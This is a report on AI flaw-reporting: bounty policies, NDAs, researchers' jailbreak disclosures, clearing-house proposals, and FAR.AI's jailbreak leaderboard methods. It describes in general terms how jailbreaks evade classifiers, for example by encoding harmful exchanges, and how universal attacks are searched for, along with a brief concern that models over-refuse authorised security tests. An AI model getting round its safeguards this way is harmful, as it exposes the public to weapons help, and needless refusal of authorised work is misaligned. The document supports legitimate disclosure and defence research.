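By 2025, many AI companies had published rules for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such rules at 264 AI companies. They chose the companies from product lists compiled by the market-research firm Gartner, to avoid firms that advertise AI but barely use it. They searched bug-bounty platforms, the web and each company's own site. At 96 companies, or 36 per cent, they found no way to report a flaw of any kind.

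Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check consistency, two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then labelled the rest.

The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

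| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The three companies that accept jailbreaks make up about 1 per cent of the sample. The true number may be higher, because most policies don't mention jailbreaks and some companies may accept them under general rules. Ten companies also ran private bounties whose scope the researchers couldn't see.

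Companies excluded AI flaws for several reasons. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five objected that the flaw couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

Google's point about the user's own session makes sense in ordinary security, where a flaw usually matters because it exposes someone else's data or account. A user who talks a chatbot into writing something offensive has done nothing to other users. But the argument fails when a chatbot gives help with weapons, because the people at risk are outside the conversation. Piao and colleagues argue similarly that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting grammar in an abusive letter, but a chatbot, unlike a spell-checker, can give the writer expertise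 he lacks.

Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith, compared with 18 per cent of those that didn't. Most companies that published rewards for AI flaws paid the same for them as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity and four paid less, but none paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

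The rules were also changing quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened new reporting channels since the study ended.

### OpenAI's three bounties

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, it asked researchers to send model safety issues through a separate form. The company explained that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The bounty continues as the Security Bug Bounty and had rewarded reports of 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

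In November 2026, OpenAI increased its bug bounty rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The highest base reward is still $100,000, for exceptional critical findings, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000.

The increase doesn't appear to cover jailbreaks. Pogorelec describes rewards for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software and doesn't mention jailbreaks. Someone who breaks into ChatGPT's servers could therefore earn several times as much as someone who gets ChatGPT to explain how to make a biological weapon.

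OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty also excludes jailbreaks, according to *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a guide by the consultancy Generation Digital. OpenAI (2026) introduced the programme on 25 March to cover abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It is open to the public, and Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, put the maximum reward at $7,500. Most of the published examples concern AI agents, such as an attacker planting text that makes someone else's agent leak private information.

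The Safety Bug Bounty also requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. An attack that works 30 per cent of the time would not qualify, although an attacker who tried it on ten people could expect to succeed against three.

OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program is a private bounty for universal jailbreaks that defeat the company's biological safeguards. It grew out of a temporary contest on GPT-5.5 that ended on 27 July 2026. OpenAI made the programme permanent from GPT-5.6 onwards and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. It may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

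### Anthropic's two sets of terms

Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to join Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, as they must at OpenAI. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, with very different terms.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Reward | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other companies? |
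|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal, biology | $50,000 | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Up to $35,000 in the last campaign with published results | Only with consent, even after a repair | Unclear |
| Anthropic's HackerOne channel | Cyber, on Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Yes |

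Anyone can use the HackerOne channel without signing an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the channel but doubt that the subject's danger explains why its terms are so much more open. They think Anthropic was responding to pressure, since the government's action over Fable 5 gave the company a strong reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well.

Biological threats have no quick fix, which justifies more secrecy about the details of a biological jailbreak. But Anthropic could accept a report without letting the finder publish it, so the need for secrecy doesn't explain why people outside the bounty program should have no open channel for reporting one.

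In all three programmes, the company that made the model also judges the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that participants in the two paid bounties can't see the grading criteria, although Anthropic shared sample checklists in the tests of its final classifier system.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, but Piao and colleagues counted Google and Meta among the nine companies that most actively encouraged reports of other AI flaws.

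Google directs people to the reporting tools inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A second form is for content that breaks the law in the user's country, and Google warns there that it may take no action. Both are for reporting a bad answer and have no place to explain the method that produced it. This is a serious limitation when reporting a universal jailbreak, because blocking one answer doesn't stop the same method from producing thousands of others.

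SpaceXAI's bounty excludes model issues and gives an email address for them instead.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The grade covers much more than reporting channels, which is presumably why Google scored as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that pay for jailbreaks.

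### One attack and three companies

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), Thomas Rivasseau, a researcher at McGill University, gives an unusually detailed account of trying to report a jailbreak. He had found a way to hide harmful exchanges from classifiers by encoding them. The method worked to varying degrees on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he had to report it three times.

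He first wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and tried again on 20 May. He received no meaningful feedback and could find no other way to report a jailbreak. He then found safety researchers' email addresses on Anthropic's papers and wrote to them. One replied, accepted a detailed report and promised to pass it to the right teams.

OpenAI responded much better. Rivasseau filled in its content-reporting form on 20 May and got useful replies within days. He sent a full transcript of the successful attack on GPT-5.5, and support staff thanked him and forwarded his findings to the relevant people.

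He reported the attack to Google twice on the same day through the tool built into Gemini, with screenshots, and heard nothing back.

By 5 June, the Gemini model Rivasseau had tested was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model that doesn't let users switch off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. Rivasseau had told his contact at Anthropic that requiring this step was the easiest way to stop the attack. He would like to think his report played a part in the decision, but neither company has confirmed any connection. Fable 5 came out less than three weeks after his second email, which left little time for an outside report to influence its design.

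Anthropic may have had reasons to give the report low priority. The attack worked best on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that the company had already scheduled for retirement. On Sonnet 4.5 it produced so little detail that Rivasseau calls the result more of a proof of concept. He made only five attempts in each test, and even five successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 55 per cent. But a short reply could have explained this to him and shown him that someone had read the report.

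Rivasseau's paper appeared in September 2026, more than three months after he contacted all three companies. It describes the method in general terms, but he is withholding the code until the companies have adequate defences. Anthropic's new HackerOne channel would not have helped much with his main examples, which involved explosives rather than cyberattacks.

### A jailbreak that worked on many companies' models

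Rich Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with a more powerful jailbreak, which he found by accident. In the summer of 2025 he was working at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He had built a tool that wrote realistic examples of AI agents misbehaving, so that researchers could train monitors to catch such behaviour, and he planned to release the code. On 9 September he checked whether someone could turn part of the tool into a jailbreak. By his account, he had a jailbreak working on one model within about three hours, and within days it worked on three of the four leading models he tried.

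He began contacting the affected companies that month. Some had official channels, but he had to reach others through personal contacts. In October he sent a report to SpaceXAI's safety address. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

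Some developers blocked the jailbreak, while others released new models that were still vulnerable. When Barton-Cooper tested it in 2026 on 23 models from seven companies, three recent Claude models did not fully comply with any of 179 harmful requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its reasoning turned down, complied with about a third of them.

SpaceXAI's newer models resisted the jailbreak far better than the one he had first tested. The company may have acted on his email or improved its safeguards in general, but it never told him which.

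Barton-Cooper eventually published his results with only a very general description of the jailbreak. He had to decide for himself how much was safe to reveal, and he kept the prompt private because it would have been easy to reuse. He has shared it with the companies he could reach and offers a fuller account to other affected companies and to government AI safety institutes.

### The dispute over confidentiality

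A researcher who joins one of the two paid bounties is more likely to get a reply, but has to accept its non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent.

Companies have the strongest case for secrecy before they have fixed the model, because anyone could copy a published jailbreak and use it to get dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to secrecy that, unlike an embargo, has no end date. They argue that unless jailbreaks are eventually published, the public and policymakers cannot tell how serious the risk is or how quickly companies respond. They believe that the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than public safety.

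Anthropic's publications weaken this criticism somewhat. The company has reported how many universal jailbreaks participants found in its bounty programs, including four against one version of its classifiers, so its NDA doesn't keep every bad result hidden. But Anthropic decided what to publish and when, and a participant who disagreed with its account would need the company's permission to say so.

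There is also some reason to keep the details secret after a repair, because the jailbreak may still work on other companies' models. That is a reason to tell those companies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether either NDA allows it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share such information with each other, though how much they use the agreement isn't public.

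Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to keep covering full prompts and harmful answers, but to let participants describe their work in general terms after a repair or a deadline. Participants could also report a jailbreak to governments and other affected companies. Anthropic already allows much of this in its cyber channel, so the terms are workable for at least one kind of jailbreak.

The two sides also disagree about how NDAs affect researchers' willingness to report. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially with no guarantee of payment. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, one Hacker News commenter was interested in the work but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". These objections are weak evidence that NDAs deter many reports, since about 800 people applied to Anthropic's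 first bounty. However, the companies don't know what the people who didn't apply would have found.

A researcher who doesn't report a jailbreak to the company can still publish it on social media or sell it. Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could push people towards the black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may ignore reports for legal reasons. If someone later uses a jailbreak to cause harm, a record showing that the company knew about it could help the victims prove negligence. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting it, although the company later retreated from that position. The testimony shows a motive, but it doesn't show that any company left a particular report unanswered for that reason, since overworked staff or a badly monitored inbox would have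 the same result.

Rivasseau's case gives some support to Google's separate objection that jailbreaks need long-term work. He agrees that jailbreaks like his are inherently hard to fix, and he expects encoded messages to keep getting past classifiers. But he also identified a simple change that would stop the current version of his attack. Google could make such changes without claiming to have solved the underlying problem, but it would first have to give researchers a way to describe how an attack works.

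## Proposals for shared flaw reports, legal protection and a clearing house

Rivasseau and Barton-Cooper each had to contact every affected company separately. In March 2025, more than a year before either published his account, 34 researchers proposed a system in which a single report would reach every affected company. Longpre and Appel, two of the 34, summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). It combines a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow published rules, bounties for a wider range of flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone who needs to act on it.

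### One flaw in three companies' models

An invented example shows how the parts would work together. A library's reading app uses a chatbot instructed not to give away the endings of novels. Ana, a researcher, finds a wording that gets it to reveal an ending anyway. She tries it 200 times on each of three companies' models, and it works 60 times on model A, 24 on model B and 3 on model C. The left-hand column lists the information that Longpre and Appel want in a report.

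| Field | Ana's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Models A, B and C, with the version of each |
| Timestamps | When she ran the tests |
| Description | The model reveals endings it has instructions to keep secret |
| How to reproduce it | Her wording and the settings she used |
| Policy violated | Each company's rule that its model should follow an app-maker's instructions |
| Tags for setting priorities | Little harm, several companies affected |
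| How often it happens | 30%, 12% and 1.5% of attempts |

Longpre and Appel recommend the last field for flaws in a model's output. With model C, if the company's staff tried Ana's wording five times, they would have a 93 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. If they knew the failure rate, they could work out that they need about 200 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

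The Center would send the report to all three companies and to the maker of the library's app. It would also set an embargo, after which the report would become public, and decide what to do if company B asked for more time. A shared date matters because if company A repaired its model in a week and announced it, anyone reading the announcement could try the same attack on models B and C.

Ana also needs legal protection, because she ran 600 automated queries and many companies' terms of service forbid automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel want each company to publish rules of engagement for testers and to promise not to take legal action unless it has evidence that a tester broke them. This wording favours the researcher, who doesn't have to prove good faith. But the company writes the rules, and narrow ones would leave her with little protection. A promise not to sue also doesn't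 stop the company from closing her account or a public prosecutor from charging her.

Under the proposal, Ana could report anonymously and still answer the company's questions while it reproduced the flaw, which ordinary email doesn't allow. She might also get paid, because Longpre and Appel want bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Companies that include AI in their bounties often accept only security flaws, and hers exposes nobody's data.

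### FLARE-AI

On 1 July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a working version of the form with a partly working system for delivering reports. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Only two included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although people who receive reports said they needed this information to decide what was urgent.

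The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

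The software then produces a file that other organisations' systems can read. It suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, and the reporter chooses among them or downloads the file. Ana would fill in one form instead of three, and the form would save her more time if she had more companies to tell. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

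Most of those deliveries did not work at launch. Zhu and her co-authors describe FLARE-AI as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University lists its Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, among the recipients a user can choose. Once it has a report, the institute can coordinate a repair among the affected companies, as CERT/CC does for ordinary software.

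There is little evidence of FLARE-AI's use. Security researchers tried early prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer terms and more options to answer "unknown". The sessions showed that experts could complete the form, but not that companies would act on the reports. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling, and there appears to be no public count of reports filed since the launch.

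### Who would run a clearing house

Even with a form for submitting reports, somebody has to check them, settle disputes over timing and make sure that slow companies respond. Several groups have proposed a clearing house to do this, and the US government has opened one for a related purpose.

| Proposal | Who runs it | Must companies take part? | What gets published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center (Longpre and Appel) | A new central body | No duty proposed | Flaw reports, after a delay |
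| Jailbreak clearing house (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | An independent organisation | No, it relies on companies agreeing to join | Researchers' accounts after the embargo, and statistics for each model |
| Standing intake process (CNAS) | CAISI and the National Security Agency | Not specified | Whatever officials authorise |
| Gold Eagle (US government) | The Treasury, with other agencies | No | Repairs for software flaws; other details are unclear |

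Barton-Cooper and Gleave give the most detailed plan for handling jailbreaks. The clearing house they propose would accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard. Outside specialists would check whether answers that looked dangerous really were. The clearing house would notify every affected company and the relevant government agencies at the same time, so officials would learn of a finding like Amazon's through the same channel as the developer instead of from a phone call. Participating companies would pay for the bounties and could share examples of attacks through the clearing house to train their classifiers.

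The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the company took to repair them. This would show which companies leave reports unanswered. The repair times would be the most useful figures. A raw count could mislead, because a popular model attracts more attackers and could collect more reports than an obscure one even if it is harder to break. To compare models fairly, the clearing house would also need to know how many people had tried to break each one and for how long.

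CNAS would put the government in charge. Besides reproducing reported jailbreaks, CAISI and the National Security Agency would coordinate the response across government and meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Government testers with classified knowledge may be better at judging some threats than an independent body. But officials would decide when to publish, and CNAS proposes no deadline like CERT/CC's 45 days, so a researcher who objects to a company's non-disclosure agreement might see little improvement.

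The government's own clearing house is meant to find and check flaws in ordinary software and organise the repairs. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury 30 days to form the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, on a voluntary basis. If Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to find a new bug in a program, the order would have covered the bug but not the technique that got Fable 5 to look for it.

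The White House announced the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency CISA are helping the Treasury run it. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), noted that the announcement did not identify the participants, explain how the programme would choose which software to test, or specify whether all findings would be shared in the same way.

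Experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) disagreed about whether Gold Eagle was worth having. Alex Stamos thought the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had tasked with raising awareness of vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris saw value in a body that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted that the Treasury should lead it, because researchers and software companies have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA.

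Like Gold Eagle, separate projects started by IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security firm Chainguard aim to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects that every new flaw will come with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". If several clearing houses for jailbreaks appear, AI researchers could also have to work out whom to tell first, which is part of the problem the clearing houses were supposed to solve.

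### What the law protects

A researcher who tests a commercial model without permission takes several legal risks. The company's terms of service may forbid the test, which would let the company close the researcher's account or claim breach of contract. US computer-crime law punishes people who access a computer without authorisation, and the company might argue that breaking its terms ended the researcher's authorisation. In the June order, Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order has no exception for research, although its main target is not someone who questions a chatbot through their own account.

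Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security research already has one. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI research asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research, such as testing whether a model produces sexually explicit material. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that a lack of clear protection was likely to discourage good-faith work, and pointed to the many people who had signed a letter saying so. The signatures show that the worry was common, but they don't measure how much research people abandoned.

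The NTIA, the US agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the idea, but the Librarian refused it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201, and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the office was taking no position on whether such research was a good idea.

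The final rule refused the exemption but still helped researchers. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the office to confirm that the usual techniques of this research don't violate Section 1201, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that the rule did so. Researchers who use only those techniques therefore don't need an exemption. But even an exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts, so the main problem Perlmutter identified remains. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round on 9 June 2026 and issued its proposed rules on 28 October.

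The safe harbours that Piao and colleagues found in many companies' policies fill part of the gap. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that provide them. Asking a model for harmful answers also usually breaks its usage policy. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can therefore have less protection than one who finds a way into the company's servers.

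The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for some researchers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators access to their riskiest models, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they meet certain conditions. But signing is voluntary, and evaluators have to apply to the company for access, which someone who finds a jailbreak by chance, as Barton-Cooper did, won't have done.

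American states have mostly left researchers out of their AI laws. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures in seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates a new offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour. The measures require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which in most cases include cyberattacks.

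Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, worries that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even when the user has permission to test the system. One Michigan bill covers any large-scale attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", authorised or not. Connecticut's law instead defines a cyberattack as access that does damage and is either unauthorised or goes beyond what was authorised. The risk that developers must plan for therefore excludes authorised tests, although developers can still refuse them.

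Disclose.io calls this effect an inference. Most of these measures concern catastrophes with at least dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test would cause. Developers were also refusing such requests before the bills existed. The effect mainly concerns people who use AI to test other software, since those who test a model's own safeguards measure extra refusals as part of their work.

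### Theft, backlogs and liability

A central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign governments. Moussouris raised this objection to Gold Eagle, arguing that one break-in could give an attacker the bugs from more than a thousand projects, with no need to hack each one. The danger may be greater for jailbreaks, because a stolen software bug is much less useful once users install the repair, while a stolen collection of jailbreaks would show an attacker which approaches tend to work, including on future models. The training examples that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to exchange would be especially useful to an attacker.

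FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but the recipients still store them. If a reporter sends full details to 12 organisations, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in during the embargo, the chance that at least one copy leaks is about 11 per cent. A reporter can lower that chance by sending the attack itself only to the affected developers and a general description to everyone else, since databases that track trends don't need a working prompt.

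Too many reports could also overwhelm a clearing house, even if no attacker is involved. Gold Eagle takes in reports through VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC already uses to coordinate repairs, and VINCE will use AI to sort them. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Reports could then wait for weeks or months. Suppose 30 arrive each week and the analysts can handle 25. After a year, 260 are waiting, and a new one waits more than ten weeks for an analyst. CERT/CC's normal embargo would run out about a month before an analyst saw the report. Reports from FLARE-AI would add to CERT/CC's work.

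Better AI models have made it easier to weed out false reports of software bugs, and Lorenc considers the worry about checking bug reports "probably a bit outdated". Jailbreaks are harder to check automatically. A tester can rerun the attack, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the answer would really help someone make a weapon, and few people have that expertise.

A clearing house could keep out weak reports by restricting who may submit them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have it verify every reporter's identity, which would also make it harder to collect bounties under several names. Longpre and Appel want companies to accept anonymous reports, partly because researchers without legal protection have good reason not to give their names. A clearing house could accept both kinds and read the verified reports first, but then an anonymous researcher with a serious finding might wait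 longest. Stronger safe harbours would ease this conflict because fewer researchers would need to stay anonymous.

A company might ignore flaw reports for fear of creating evidence against itself. A clearing house would make this tactic less effective, because an outside body would hold a dated copy of each report and the company could not plausibly deny having received it. Prompt repairs would also leave a record in the company's favour. But a company that expects its record to be poor has a strong reason not to join, and none of these proposals would clearly compel it to.

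## Independent evaluators: publishing results without the attacks

Outsiders can compare safeguards across companies without a clearing house by attacking each company's models in the same way and publishing the scores while keeping the working attacks private. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave leads, took this approach with its AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of flagship models from four companies. The team tried to get the models to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost an average of $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

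### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting ideas from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some contain the harmful request, for example inside a piece of fiction, while others disguise its wording or add a false claim of authority. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible attacks. The team tested 1,500 of these. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

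Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have required too many resources, so the team tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests from each of the five fields. If it worked on at least half of the eight in a field, they tried it on 24 more from that field, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one field, so an attack that worked only on requests about explosives could qualify.

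Three automatic graders judged each answer. It had to comply with the request, stay on the subject and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The graders did not check whether those details were accurate.

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. Someone as experienced as the red-teamer would usually need only one or two tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok.

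### Estimating the cost of a reliable jailbreak

The $58 figure is the cost of the random search on Grok, about $3,700, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. If all 63 were small variations on one trick, this average could greatly understate the cost of finding that trick.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker who needs just one jailbreak should expect to pay. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and goes on to a full test of 103 only if at least four succeed. The expected cost is

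c × n × (V / S) × R

Here c is the average price of a query and n is the average number of queries used on each candidate. V is the number of candidates, and S is the number expected to pass both tests. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different and rises as they become more alike.

Suppose a query costs 2 cents and a tenth of the candidates pass the quick test. The attacker then spends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, or 35 cents, on each candidate. If 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests, the attacker expects to test 50 candidates to find one that does, at a total cost of $17.50. If the working jailbreaks are so alike that R is 3, the estimate rises to $52.50.

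By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says jailbreaking either model cost under $300, which is true of the simple averages but not of the fuller estimate for Gemini. It also gives $24 as the cost for Grok in cyber, where the fuller estimate is $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order. Neither includes the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

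For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI could give only a lower bound of $14,200. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate is probably no higher than 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would probably need at least 333 tries on average. Some would succeed sooner, though. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, the chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100 tries is about 26 per cent.

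The bound is the same wherever the random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. It therefore reflects how much FAR.AI searched and can't show which of these safeguards is strongest.

### What it means that two models held

On 3 August, five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who is also one of the leaderboard's authors, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is compatible with the leaderboard's results, because FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust to its answers, such as UK AISI's automated attack. These are the most likely to beat strong safeguards, but running them on so many requests would have been too expensive.

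FAR.AI also tested the models only in conversation, not as agents carrying out long tasks. "Held" therefore means that a model withstood 1,500 fixed attacks built largely from public ideas. The result is still useful because amateurs are more likely to copy a known trick than develop a new one, and because two of the four models failed the same test.

Errors in the grading make the result a little less certain. Members of the team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the automatic graders had wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes, but had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If the graders missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent.

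In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, which may partly explain why the random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for any of the four flagship models. If the misses were spread evenly, even a perfect attack would score about 67 per cent on average, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. They can't have been spread that evenly, because the red-teamer's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, an earlier model.

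Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted successful attacks, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between companies. There is little evidence for that claim for the strongest models. The hand check included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a real success. This is reassuring about those models, but it leaves no way to tell how often the graders would miss a success against them.

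### Two other public comparisons

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI, published its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Gray Swan, the company that ran one of Anthropic's bounties, keeps a running record of test results for new models.

| | FAR.AI | MLCommons | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Flagship models from four companies, reached through their servers | Eight models that anyone can download | 54 in its tests of chemical and biological safeguards |
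| Source of attacks | Mostly public ideas, recombined | Known techniques | Paid public contests |
| Attack budget | 1,500 attacks, most dropped after a short trial | One message per attack, no follow-up | Score is for a single attempt |
| What the score measures | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Increase in unsafe answers under attack | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| What stays private | Details of working attacks, full transcripts | Attacks, details of the grader, each model's results by subject | Test items |

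In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent each model 264 harmful requests in plain form and then again inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap. The increase was largest for subjects that models normally refuse, such as violent crime, where the share rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent.

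Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests. The automatic grader may also have failed to decode their answers.

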